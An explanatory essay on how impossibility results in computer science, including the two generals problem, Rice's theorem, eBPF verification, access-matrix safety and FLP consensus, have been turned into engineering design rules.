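# How impossibility theorems in computer science have been used as design rules

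## What does an impossibility theorem say, and what can an engineer take from it?

An impossibility theorem in computer science is a proof that no system of a certain kind can meet a certain set of requirements. The most famous example follows from Alan Turing's work of 1936: no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Researchers have since proved hundreds more, about networks, databases, cryptography, official statistics and machine learning. Most began as pure theory, but engineers, standards bodies and governments have turned some into design rules, which constrain what they build. For example, such a proof can set the minimum number of servers in a cluster or lead a census bureau to add random noise to its tables.

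How well a proof supports a rule depends on what exactly the proof covers.

### Model, requirements, claim

An impossibility theorem starts from a list of requirements and a model, which is a mathematical description of the machines, the network between them and the ways they can fail. The claim is that every system in the model has at least one execution, or possible run, that violates at least one requirement.

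Different systems may fail at different requirements, so the theorem does not show that any particular requirement is unattainable. A system counts as failing if it violates a requirement in even one possible execution, however rare. Computer scientists call this worst-case reasoning, and they often picture an adversary who picks the inputs, delays the messages and decides which machines crash. Unless the model includes probabilities, a system that fails once in a billion years counts as failing just as much as one that fails every week.

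Requirements come in two kinds. A safety property says that nothing bad ever happens, such as an airline selling one seat twice. A liveness property says that something good eventually happens, such as every booking request getting a reply. A finite log can prove that a system broke a safety property, but not that it broke a liveness property, because the missing reply might still come. Proofs about liveness therefore have to construct executions that go on forever.

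An early case shows why the model and the requirements need separate treatment. In 1976, as Lynch recounts in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (1989), Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard were studying mutual exclusion, the problem of letting several running programs (processes) share a resource that only one may use at a time. Earlier papers had each offered an algorithm for a slightly different, loosely worded version of the problem. Cremers and Hibbard asked how many values a single shared variable must be able to take for two processes to share the resource fairly. To prove anything, they first had to specify which programs they would allow and, separately, what would count as success. They then showed that two values are too few. Three are enough, and two are enough without the fairness requirement.

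Their proof relies on the limits of what a process can observe. Because the variable can hold only two values, there must be two situations in which it holds the same value and the first process is in the same internal state, but the second process is using the resource in one and is not trying to use it in the other. The first process should wait if the second is using the resource and proceed if it isn't. But it has the same information in both situations, so it does the same thing in both, which is wrong in one of them. Nancy Lynch, a computer scientist at MIT, counted more than 100 impossibility proofs about distributed computing (computing spread over several machines or processes) and found that all of them rely on this idea, the limits of local knowledge.

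Small changes to a theorem's statement can change the result a lot. Cremers and Hibbard let a process read and update the variable in one indivisible step. If reading and writing are separate steps, one variable is not enough, however many values it can hold, and *n* processes need at least *n* variables. The result also depends on the fairness condition. With the original, more powerful kind of variable, a fixed limit on how often others may overtake a waiting process requires at least *n* + 1 values. If the condition is only that nobody waits forever, about *n*/2 values are enough. Lynch and her colleagues found the algorithm that uses about *n*/2 values while trying to prove that it could not exist, and she estimates that she guesses wrong on such questions about half the time. A careless statement can also make a theorem true but useless. For example, it is impossible to keep granting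 a resource to new users if users are never required to give it back.

### Four kinds of limit

Turing's result is an example of undecidability. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input. A lower bound leaves the task possible but sets a minimum on the resources it requires. For example, if *n* machines in a ring have to elect one of themselves as leader, and messages can take any length of time, the number of messages they need in the worst case grows at least in proportion to *n* log *n*. Lynch counts lower bounds as impossibility results, which is reasonable, since no system can meet a requirement to use fewer messages than the bound.

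Other theorems show that requirements conflict even though each can be met alone. *The Essential Nancy Lynch*, Brooker's engineer's guide to her papers, describes one of the best known. In a network with no limit on message delays, no algorithm can keep a piece of shared data both consistent and available in all executions. Finally, some results are conditional, meaning they hold only if an unproved conjecture is true. For example, if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no fast method can find the shortest tour for every possible set of cities. Computer scientists call this tour problem NP-hard.

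An engineer may be able to provide the resources that a lower bound requires, but if a theorem shows that desired properties conflict, the engineer has to choose between them.

### The Two Generals

The two generals problem gives the shortest proof that requirements can conflict, and it has daily consequences for anyone who writes network software. According to *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), the problem first appeared in 1975 under another name and became widely known after the database researcher Jim Gray described it in 1978. It matters for databases because two databases often have to ensure that either both record a transaction or neither does.

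*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army camped on hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. The divisions will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. They have not agreed on a plan in advance, and they can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

The model has two generals, A and B, who each follow a fixed procedure and act only on their starting information and the messages they have received. Any message may be lost. Their procedures must meet three requirements. Either both generals attack or neither does (agreement). If no message ever arrives, neither attacks. In at least one execution both attack, since procedures that never lead to an attack would be useless.

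Suppose some procedure meets all three conditions. Then both generals attack in some executions. Messages that arrive after both have made their final decisions change nothing, so we can assume the enemy captures them. Among the executions that end in an attack, take one with the fewest delivered messages, and call that number *d*. The generals never attack if no messages are delivered, so *d* is at least 1. Suppose the last delivered message went from A to B.

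Now run the procedure again with one change: the enemy captures that last message and everything sent after it. From where A stands, nothing is different. A has sent the same messages up to that point and received the same ones, because whatever B sent earlier could not depend on a message that B did not yet have. A gets no news of the loss. So A attacks, as before, and by agreement B must attack too. But now both have attacked after only *d* − 1 delivered messages, although *d* was the smallest possible number. This is a contradiction, so no such procedure exists. (If the last message went from B to A, swap the names.)

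Because a messenger could be lost, any procedure that satisfies the first two requirements never leads to an attack, even on a night when every messenger gets through. Mike Dahlin likewise teaches students at the University of Texas that retries cannot guarantee that two computers act at the same time, even if all the messages arrive and neither computer crashes.

Halpern and Moses explain in terms of knowledge why acknowledgements do not help. When the first message arrives, B knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows it. When B's reply arrives, A knows this, but B does not know that the reply arrived. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge about what the other knows. A guaranteed joint attack would require every level at once, a state called common knowledge, in which everyone knows the plan, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

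The proof relies on the enemy's power to capture every message from some point on, but weakening the enemy slightly does not always make the problem solvable. *Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem* (2021) shows that the task is still impossible when the enemy can capture any set of messages except all of them, though the proof is less simple. Other restrictions on the losses do permit a solution, so an engineer who wants to apply the theorem has to know which losses the real network can produce.

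The proof does not involve probability. Suppose A commits to attacking at dawn and sends twenty messengers by separate roads, each with a one-in-ten risk of capture, and B attacks if at least one arrives. If the captures are independent, the generals fail to act together with probability 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. This plan does not meet the theorem's standard, which allows no chance of failure, but most armies would accept the risk.

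### What engineers do instead

The generals' problem arises whenever one computer asks another to do something that matters. Suppose a shop asks a bank to charge a customer $100 and hears nothing back. The request may never have arrived, or the bank may have made the charge and the network lost the reply. The shop cannot tell which happened. If it asks again, it may charge the customer twice, and if it doesn't, it may never get paid.

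The usual rule is to attach a unique number to the request and repeat the request, with the same number, until an answer comes. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, official guidance from Amazon's cloud business, describes the mechanism. ("Idempotent" means that doing something several times has the same effect as doing it once.) The server looks up the number. If the number is new, the server carries out the request, stores the response with the number and sends it. If the number is already recorded, the server only resends the stored response. Recording the number and making the change must succeed or fail together, because a crash between the two could cause the server to carry out the request twice.

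Google's *Request identification* sets much the same rule for the company's own programming interfaces. In *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, Jena and Dalal (2025) proposed a standard way to carry such a number in ordinary web requests.

The theorem still holds under this rule, which keeps one safety property, that the customer never pays twice, and gives up agreement at any fixed moment. The bank acts on the first copy it receives without waiting to learn whether the shop knows, so for a while the shop does not know that the bank has acted. The two accounts come to match if a retry and its answer eventually get through, but they may not if the line never recovers. No number of retries can guarantee that they will match by a given date.

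### From "something must go" to "this must go"

That is acceptable for a bank and fatal for a general, even though the proof applies equally to both. A charge that only the bank knows about does little harm in ten minutes, but a division that attacks alone is destroyed.

Several other responses are equally consistent with the theorem. A commander who cannot accept any risk of attacking alone can stay on the hill forever, which preserves agreement but gives up usefulness. Another can send twenty messengers and accept a tiny chance of disaster. A third might lay a cable that the enemy cannot cut, which changes the model and leaves the requirements alone. The theorem rules out meeting all the requirements under the stated conditions. A design rule also specifies what to give up, which requires a premise about how bad each loss would be or what the system is for. No proof supplies that premise.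 It can be wrong even if the mathematics is right, and it may hold for one product but not the next, which is a good reason to write it down beside the theorem.

### What such results are good for

Near the end of her survey, Lynch concedes that impossibility results do not let computers do anything new. She says their most obvious use is to show when to stop trying to devise or improve an algorithm, in systems development as well as in research.

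But she thinks most systems developers will keep trying even after someone shows them the proof, and she attributes this to flexible goals rather than obstinacy. If they cannot have something absolutely, they may settle for having it with high enough probability, and because of the theorem they then state more clearly what their system achieves. She knew the field well but offers no data for this impression. The request number fits it closely, and so does a line of work that Brooker singles out, in which researchers who could not guarantee exact agreement among machines found that they could get arbitrarily close and still guarantee finishing.

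Impossibility results also lead researchers to look for ways around a limit. Lynch gives the example of randomized algorithms, which researchers developed because of the limits they had proved for deterministic ones.

Her other main answer is that a proof forces people to state their assumptions, and she has an example from her own work. She, Yishay Mansour and Alan Fekete studied how to deliver messages reliably over a channel that loses packets. They proved that reliable delivery is impossible if a crash can wipe a machine's memory. It is also impossible if packets can carry only a limited set of labels and there is a fixed limit on how many packets a message needs when all goes well. Both proofs rely on the fact that a protocol built to survive losses must send extra packets. The channel can hold some back and release them later, and the receiver will mistake them for a new message.

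Lynch reports that network engineers had regarded all this as folk wisdom, but she doubts that any of them would have noticed the condition about packets per message. Other researchers soon showed that the impossibility depended on that condition. They found a protocol that needs only finitely many labels because it uses more and more packets for each successive message. Nobody would deploy it, since it keeps getting slower.

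Request numbers serve the same purpose as those labels, and current guidance addresses both dangers. AWS tells developers to keep the numbers in persistent storage, such as a database. Google recommends long random identifiers, whose supply is finite but large enough that an accidental repeat is not a practical worry.

AWS defines an idempotent service as one that guarantees to process each request "exactly once", a claim that still needs tidying up in the way Lynch describes. The same guidance advises developers to delete old numbers regularly, and Google lets each service choose any reasonable period for honouring them. A retry that arrives after the deletion looks like a new request, and the server will carry it out again. The service can guarantee to act at most once while it keeps the number, and exactly once if some copy of the request arrives in that time and the server manages to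 carry it out.

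## How did undecidability shape program checkers and restricted languages?

Many computer systems must check whether a program is safe before running it. An operating system may let users load code into its core, and an aircraft maker needs to know that flight software will not crash in the air. Turing's theorem limits what any such check can achieve. Designers have responded by accepting false alarms, restricting the programs and restricting the data that programs read.

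### The proof and the choice it leaves

No program can always determine correctly whether any given program will eventually stop, or halt, on a given input. Programs are text, so a program can take another program, or itself, as input. If a program D could always determine halting correctly, it could be used to write a program G that reads the text of a program *p* and uses D to check whether *p* halts on its own text. G would loop forever if D output yes and halt if D output no. When run on its own text, G would do the opposite of what D predicted, so D would be wrong about G.

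In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result by proving that every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", remain easy. The proof starts with a property that a program looping silently forever lacks and some program *q* has. To find out whether a machine M halts on an input *w*, one can build a program that first runs M on *w* silently and then behaves like *q*. This program has the property exactly when M halts on *w*, so a checker for the property would solve the halting problem. If the silent program has the property, the same argument works for the property's negation.

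In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, open since the eighteenth century, is true. It is only a few lines long, but nobody can certify it without proving the conjecture.

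Ideally a checker would always finish, never pass a bad program and never reject a good one. A checker that did all three for every program would decide whether any given program misbehaves, which Rice's theorem rules out, but a checker can do any two. A checker that rejects everything finishes and never passes a bad program, and useful checkers of this type reject fewer programs. A checker that passes every program that behaves well for a thousand steps finishes and never rejects a good program, but a bad program may not misbehave until step 1,001. A checker that need not finish can run the program and reject it as soon as it misbehaves. It makes no mistakes, but it never finishes checking a good program that runs forever.

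Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle decide whether a program will ever misbehave by running it for long enough. A program with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* states, so if it has not misbehaved after that many steps, it has repeated a state and never will. But 300 bits give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Checking only the first *T* steps does not help much either. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right about those steps must, for some programs, do about as much work as running them for *T* steps.

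### Accepting false alarms

Compilers and analysers that must never miss an error usually rely on abstract interpretation, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The analyser runs the program on descriptions that cover many inputs, such as "*i* is between 0 and 99", instead of on each input separately. The descriptions include every value that can occur, but may also include values that cannot. The program is therefore safe if the descriptions contain no bad value, but a bad value may be either a real bug or a false alarm.

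For example, a loop might set *i* to 0 and then, as long as *i* < 100, clear entry *i* of an array and add 1 to *i*. The analyser starts with the interval [0, 0]. After one pass *i* may be 0 or 1, which gives [0, 1], and after another pass the interval is [0, 2]. Following this growth step by step could take as long as running the program, so the analyser jumps to [0, ∞), which is called widening, and then checks whether that interval is large enough. Inside the loop, the test *i* < 100 cuts the interval to [0, 99]. Adding 1 gives [1, 100], and including the starting value gives [0, 100]. This lies within [0, ∞), so the jump was sound, and the analyser can now use the tighter interval. The program only accesses the array when *i* is in [0, 99], so an array of 100 entries is big enough.

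Intervals fail when safety depends on a relation between two variables. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, describe a program that writes two records one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up *u* bytes, where *u* is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position *u* and may take up at most 800 − *u* bytes, so it ends at byte 800 at the latest and always fits. But an interval analysis treats the start and the length separately:

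- start: [0, 800]
- length: [800, 800] − [0, 800] = [0, 800]
- end: [0, 800] + [0, 800] = [0, 1600]

Since 1600 is more than 800, the analyser raises an alarm about a safe program. A description that also recorded how the start and length are related would avoid this, but it would need more time and memory.

The best-known industrial success is Astrée, an analyser that Patrick Cousot and colleagues began building in Paris in 2001. In 2003 it proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 was free of run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading outside an array. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because Astrée did not have to work well on all programs. Its builders designed it for one family of control software, which avoids recursion and does not request new memory while running, and they added new kinds of description until it produced almost no false alarms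 on that family.

### Restricting the language

Airbus can spend months checking one program, but an operating system has to decide in moments whether code it has never seen is safe to run. Linux has faced this problem since version 3.18 introduced eBPF in December 2014, according to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024). eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. A bug there can crash the whole machine, so a component called the verifier checks every program as it is loaded. The verifier has to finish and must not pass a bad program, so it has to reject some good ones.

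Before Linux 5.3, according to eBPF Docs, the eBPF verifier rejected every program that contained a loop, so programmers had to write out the loop's body as many times as they needed it. Newer versions allow loops with a fixed limit, but the verifier checks every pass, so a loop that runs 100 times over 20 instructions, with a few branches, counts as several thousand instructions. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, the verifier explores at most one million instructions, and programs from unprivileged users are limited to 4,096. Most programs never come near the million, according to *Did you know?* (2023), but the developers of Cilium, a large networking project, regularly have to adjust their code to satisfy the verifier.

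Within these limits, the verifier uses a form of abstract interpretation. For each register (a slot that holds one value), it tracks an interval of possible values and the bits whose values are known. It does not track relations between registers, so it rejects the 800-byte program.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, searched the histories of popular eBPF projects and found 72 changes that developers had made to get safe programs past the verifier. The most common remedy, in 27 cases, was to break up or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. One research project had to split its two programs into seven. In 22 cases developers got the compiler to produce code that the verifier would accept. The error messages can make this work slow because, as *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026)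 points out, verification can stop far from where the verifier lost the information it needed.

Rice's theorem guarantees that the verifier rejects some safe programs, but it does not imply that the verifier had to reject these 72. Some hit a limit that the kernel's developers had chosen, and nine involved bugs in the verifier.

Two research systems, BCF and Proof-Carrying BPF, keep the verifier but let outside software help when it cannot establish that a program is safe. A solver of a kind developed from SAT solvers searches for a proof of safety, and the kernel only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding it. For the 800-byte program, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Cai and colleagues report that, with such proofs, the kernel has accepted thousands of safe programs that were previously rejected.

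They also found 13 bugs in BCF's proof checker. It accepted some steps without checking them, and a forged proof could get an unsafe program into the kernel. Their replacement, Keel, comes with a computer-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs. *BeePL* (2025) cites earlier research and published vulnerabilities showing that the ordinary verifier has also let unsafe programs through, as well as rejecting safe ones. So "never pass a bad program" is the verifier's goal, but its code has not always met it.

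Jia and colleagues drop the verifier altogether. In their system, Rex, programmers write in a restricted form of Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors. A timer stops any program that runs too long, so nobody has to predict whether a program will halt. However, Rex needs extra machinery while the program runs, and the kernel's safety now depends on the Rust compiler.

### Restricting the input

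Most attacks on networked software arrive as data, such as a message or file crafted to make the program that reads it misbehave. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues proposed that designers treat a program's valid inputs as a language and the code that reads them as a recogniser, which accepts valid inputs and rejects all others. They called the approach language-theoretic security, or LangSec.

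One approach to restricting languages relies on Noam Chomsky's ranking of formal languages. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise the simplest ones, called regular languages. Context-free languages allow nesting, like brackets inside brackets, and need memory that grows with the depth of the nesting. The top of the ranking includes languages for which no program can always finish and correctly separate valid inputs from invalid ones.

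Sassaman and colleagues drew two rules from this. Designers should choose the weakest format that does the job, and never one whose recognition is undecidable. When two programs must read a message the same way, the format should also be no more complex than a deterministic context-free language (roughly, one a program can read from left to right without guessing). For more complex formats, there is no general method for deciding whether two recognisers accept the same inputs.

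Their best example of such a disagreement comes from X.509, the format of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. They describe a certificate that lists several names: an attacker's site, two banks and a wildcard. The OpenSSL library returned only the first name, Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for both banks, and Firefox accepted it for every site on the web.

The advice is sensible, but the theorems support less of it than the article suggests. The article argues that a feature for recursive queries made the database query language SQL Turing-complete, meaning able to express any computation, and that validating it is therefore hopeless. But Turing-completeness concerns what a query does when it runs, and a checker can still tell whether the query is well formed. Undecidability becomes a problem only if the checker has to predict the query's effects. In the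 longer technical report, *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues even note that three major database systems parse SQL with deterministic context-free grammars. They favour defining the small set of queries that an application needs and generating a parser for just those, which is good practice either way.

The X.509 failures also had a more ordinary cause. Programmers had written the parsers by hand, from a specification poorly suited to generating them automatically. Although no general method can compare every pair of complex parsers, two teams can still generate theirs from the same grammar.

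As a strict prohibition, the second rule would also exclude most network protocols. According to the technical report itself, they are too complex for it because they contain fields that give the length of other fields. The rule works better as a preference. JSON, a common format for exchanging data, comes close to what the authors recommend, and the World Wide Web Consortium likewise advises using the least powerful language that suits the purpose. *CBCL* (2026) applies LangSec to a language in which software agents exchange messages.

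The technical report goes further and predicts that "good enough" solutions to undecidable problems will end in frustration. Astrée and the eBPF verifier are such solutions, and people depend on both. It helps that they can reject a difficult program and leave its author to rewrite it. A mail server can't rely on strangers to rewrite valid messages that it refuses, so the case for simple formats is stronger than the case against imperfect checkers.

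### Access rights

Undecidability results appeared in computer security long before LangSec. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied the rules by which users share files. Their model is a table, the access matrix, with a row for each user or process, a column for each file or other object, and a list of rights in each cell. To change the table, a command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a few simple operations, such as adding a right or creating a file. For example, one command might let a file's owner give a friend the right to read it.

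An owner who is about to grant someone a right would like to know whether anyone else could end up with it. Harrison and colleagues therefore asked whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell of the table that did not have it. If none could, they called the starting table safe for that right.

The commands can imitate a Turing machine, even though they contain no loops, because the table can grow without limit. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a subject (a row of the table) that owns the next one. Each subject holds a right over itself that represents the symbol in its cell. The subject for the cell being read also holds a right over itself that represents the machine's current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. When the machine reaches its final state, the right representing that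 state appears in the table for the first time. Anyone who could always predict whether a right will leak in this way could therefore solve the halting problem.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also found decidable cases. If commands cannot create anything, an algorithm can answer the question, though it probably takes exponential time. An algorithm also exists if every command performs just one operation, but that model is too weak to be realistic because a user could not create a file and become its owner in one step. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in part of the complexity proof for the one-operation case.

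The 1976 paper said that people trying to verify operating systems need not be discouraged, but would have to work on restricted or individual cases. It compared the problem to checking whether a grammar is ambiguous, which is undecidable in general although a standard test works for most programming languages.

In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder responded with a system whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size, as the textbook chapter *Foundational Results* recounts. Sandhu (1992), in *The Typed Access Matrix Model*, explains that the take-grant model, which came out of this work, was deliberately weak, and that he designed his own models to fill the gap between it and the more general 1976 access matrix model. His models give every user and object a permanent type when it is created. Safety is decidable in his Schematic Protection Model if no type can create more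 of its own type, directly or through other types. In 1992 he added types to the 1976 model and got similar results for policies in which rights are never taken away for good. Sandhu argued that most practical policies of this sort fit within the decidable cases.

But some people read the theorem too broadly. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara (2005) dispute what they call the myth that safety is undecidable whenever owners decide who may use their files. Jon Solworth and Robert Sloan had given this as the reason for a new scheme a year earlier. For the oldest scheme of this kind, by Graham and Denning, Li and Tripunitara found an algorithm that decides safety in time proportional to the cube of the input's size. For the scheme behind most relational databases, time proportional to the fourth power is enough. The general model of 1976 covers systems in which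 nobody owns anything, so a proof that safety is undecidable in that model does not settle the question for the narrower systems that people use. According to Li, Solworth and Sloan later objected to how the paper had reconstructed their scheme.

### What a checker can still promise

Pérez-Acle asks what remains possible for a gatekeeper that must decide which programs may run. The gatekeeper has one set of rules for permitting programs and another for forbidding them, and every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle considers three requirements separately: a program must never perform a forbidden operation, its published output must not depend on a secret, and it must eventually answer every request.

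The three policies are avoiding a forbidden operation, keeping secrets, and answering requests. Under each of them, no pair of rulebooks, one for evidence that a program is safe and one for evidence that it is a violator, can classify every program correctly. If a pair could, the gatekeeper could search both at the same time and would eventually find evidence in one, which would decide an undecidable question. The forbidden operation is the easiest case, because the number of steps after which it happens is evidence of a violation. One rulebook can therefore cover all the violators, but none can cover all the safe programs. For secrecy and for answering requests, no rulebook can cover all the programs of either kind.

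Any set of rules that never permits an unsafe program also excludes some safe ones, and an example is easy to construct. The program searches for evidence that the rules permit it, and performs a forbidden operation if it finds any. If the rules permitted this program, it would be unsafe, so they must exclude it. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe. It is only slightly longer than the code that checks programs against the rules.

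The positive result distinguishes the safe programs that a gatekeeper must admit from those it may admit or reject. If a decidable set contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and no forbidden program, the gatekeeper can check whether each program belongs to that set. It will then always finish, admit every required program and reject every forbidden one. No such set exists if the gatekeeper must admit every safe program.

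Pérez-Acle gives the eBPF verifier as an example of such a list, and I think this is also the most useful way for its developers to see the theorem.

A complaint about rejected programs becomes a specification when somebody writes down which programs the verifier has to accept and the developers test each new version against that list. Linux is some way from having such a list because, according to *BeePL*, even the rules for what counts as a safe eBPF program exist only informally.

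To gauge how often ordinary programs would run into undecidability, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. A simple test passed any program that behaved well for a fixed number of steps. Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. Among unsafe programs of 24 instructions, the test wrongly passed 30.2% when it ran for 8 steps, 2.9% for 16 steps and 0.2% for 32 steps. With 128 steps or more, it caught every unsafe program at every length.

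Pérez-Acle wrote a program to defeat each of eight checkers, using the trick from Turing's proof. Each program ran the checker on itself, then did the opposite of the checker's verdict. Seven of the checkers took less time than running the program in full, and all seven were wrong every time. The eighth ran the program for the whole time limit and was always right.

Even on random programs, one error persisted however long the tests ran. The secrecy test rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs at some lengths. These programs publish the same endless sequence whatever the secret is, but the secret changes how fast they publish it, so at any cut-off two copies given different secrets will have published different amounts.

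Random programs of at most 24 instructions differ too much from software that people write for the percentages to apply to real systems. The contrast with the hostile programs matters more, because it means that the right rule depends on who writes the code. An attacker can study a checker and write code that it will misjudge, so a checker that faces attackers has to be built for the worst case. For code from trusted colleagues, a quick test that is occasionally wrong may be good enough, provided that a mistake would do little harm.

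The eBPF verifier now falls somewhere in between. Jia and colleagues note that eBPF has in practice given up on accepting code from unprivileged users, so the verifier mainly protects administrators from their own mistakes. Those mistakes can still crash a machine, which is a good reason to be strict. But how many safe programs the verifier should reject for that protection depends on the damage crashes do and the programmers' time that rejections take up, and it can't be derived from Rice's theorem.

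## How did a proof that agreement is impossible lead to working agreement protocols?

A checker that cannot tell whether a program is safe can reject it and let the author try again. Servers that keep copies of the same data have no such fallback. If two customers try to book the last seat on a flight, every copy of the airline's database has to record the same winner, even if one server breaks down halfway through. This is an example of consensus, the task of getting several computers to settle on one value even though some may fail.

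The 1985 journal article *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, proved that no protocol in a very general class can guarantee consensus if even one computer may crash. Protocols that avoided this limit appeared before the article did, and data centres now run consensus protocols continuously.

### What the theorem says

The theorem concerns two or more processes that each start with a 0 or a 1 and send one another messages. A process decides by writing 0 or 1 in a register that it can write only once. No two processes may decide differently. Both outcomes must be possible, which rules out a protocol that always picks 0. In every run where at most one process crashes, some process must eventually decide.

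The processes are deterministic, so a process's state and the message it receives determine what it does next. Messages can take any length of time to arrive, processes can run at any speed, and the processes have no synchronised clocks. One process may crash without warning, and the others cannot tell a crashed process from a slow one. Fischer and colleagues proved that no protocol meets all the requirements under these conditions.

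The model's other assumptions make agreement easier. The two generals failed because the enemy could capture their messengers, but here the network eventually delivers every message, uncorrupted and exactly once. A process can also send a message to all the others in a single step. These assumptions make the theorem stronger, because a protocol that fails on such a reliable network will also fail on a less reliable one.

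The impossibility result depends on a process being able to crash partway through the protocol. The same paper gives a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of the processes are running at the start and none of them crashes later.

### How the system stays undecided

The proof assumes that some protocol meets all the requirements, then constructs a run in which that protocol never decides. A configuration consists of the state of every process and the messages still in transit. In some configurations only one outcome is possible. Others are bivalent, which means the system could still decide either 0 or 1, depending on what happens next.

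At least one starting configuration is bivalent, meaning that its inputs alone don't fix the outcome. Suppose the inputs always did. With three processes, the inputs 000 might lead to 0 and 111 to 1. Changing one input at a time gives the chain 000, 001, 011, 111, and the outcome must switch somewhere along it. Say it switches between 001 and 011, which differ only in the second process's input. If that process crashes before sending anything, the other two must still decide. They have the same information in both cases, so the same run can lead them to the same decision in both, which contradicts the assumption that the outcomes differ.

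The next step shows that no single message can force a decision. Take a bivalent configuration and any message *m* that is waiting for a process *p*. The network can always hold *m* back, delivering other messages in the meantime, so that the system is still bivalent after *m* arrives. (A step in which a process looks for a message and finds none also counts as a delivery.)

Suppose this were false, so that *m* settled the outcome no matter when it arrived. Both outcomes are still possible, so *m* must settle it as 0 after some delays and as 1 after others. Then at some point the outcome is, say, 0 if *m* arrives immediately, but 1 if another message *m*′ arrives first and *m* immediately follows.

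If *m*′ is for a different process, both delivery orders lead to the same configuration, because neither delivery affects how the other process responds to its message. That configuration cannot be bound for both 0 and 1.

If *m*′ is also for *p*, the order may matter, but only *p* can observe it directly. Suppose *p* pauses just before either message arrives. The others cannot tell whether it has crashed, so they must decide without it. After they decide, *p* resumes. If it now receives *m*, the system reaches a configuration that it could also have reached by delivering *m* at the start, so the outcome must be 0. If it receives *m*′ and then *m*, the outcome must be 1. But the others have already decided and cannot change their decision, so this case is impossible too.

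The proof then strings these delays together into a single run. The processes take turns, and at each turn one of them receives its oldest waiting message, after whatever delay keeps the system bivalent. Every process runs forever and every message arrives, but no process decides. The protocol gets stuck because it has to allow for a crash, even though none happens in this run.

Database designers had long suspected such a limit. Fischer and colleagues noted that the protocols then in use all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", a period in which one slow computer could hold up all the others indefinitely. Their theorem shows that every such protocol has this window. The researchers called for more realistic models of timing and less demanding requirements, such as reaching a decision with probability 1.

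According to the survey *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, researchers spent the next two decades getting around the theorem with randomness, timing assumptions, failure detectors and stronger ways of synchronising processes. Maurice Herlihy ranked the synchronisation methods by power. Each of the four approaches changes one of the theorem's assumptions.

### Tossing coins

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, opened with the theorem and dropped the assumption that processes are deterministic. The resulting protocol works as long as fewer than half of the processes crash. Decentralized Thoughts' *Asynchronous Agreement Part Two* (2022) sets out the tightest case, in which *f* of 2*f* + 1 processes may crash. With five processes, of which two may crash, each round goes as follows:

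1. Every process sends its current value to all five and waits for three values, because two may never come.
2. If all three values are the same, the process reports that value to everyone. Otherwise it sends a blank report.
3. Every process waits for three reports. If all three name a value, it decides on that value. If only one or two do, it adopts the value for the next round. If all three are blank, it tosses a coin to choose its next value.

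Two processes can't report different values in the same round, because any two groups of three among the five share a member, and each member sends only one value. If a process decides on 1, three processes reported 1. Any other process that collects three reports receives at least one of these and adopts 1. In the next round, every process sends 1 and decides.

In Ben-Or's protocol, an adversary who controls the network can keep the processes split for a while, but cannot control their coin tosses. Each round has some chance of bringing all the processes to the same value, so the probability that the protocol is still running shrinks towards zero. An endless run is still possible, but it has probability zero. This guarantee holds even if the adversary knows everything about the system and picks which process moves next.

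The protocol's expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of processes, but it stays constant if the number of faulty processes grows no faster than the square root of the total.

### Waiting for the network to settle

Other researchers kept the processes deterministic and changed the assumption about time. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer showed in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* that agreement remains impossible if only message delays, or only the processes' relative speeds, have a fixed limit.

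Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), studied networks between these extremes. In one version of their model, delays have a fixed but unknown limit. In the other, the limit is known but holds only from some unknown moment, which they called the global stabilization time.

An engineer might prefer to guess a time limit and treat any process that exceeds it as crashed. If the limit is too low, the protocol may soon treat every process as crashed, and the requirements don't restrict what processes treated as crashed decide.

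In the version with an unknown stabilization time, a protocol that is correct in every run where the network eventually settles never breaks a safety property, even on a network that never settles. Any violation would happen at a definite moment, and the network could still settle afterwards. The protocol would then be incorrect in a run that settles, which contradicts the assumption. So a designer can demand that processes never disagree, however badly the network behaves, and make only progress depend on timing.

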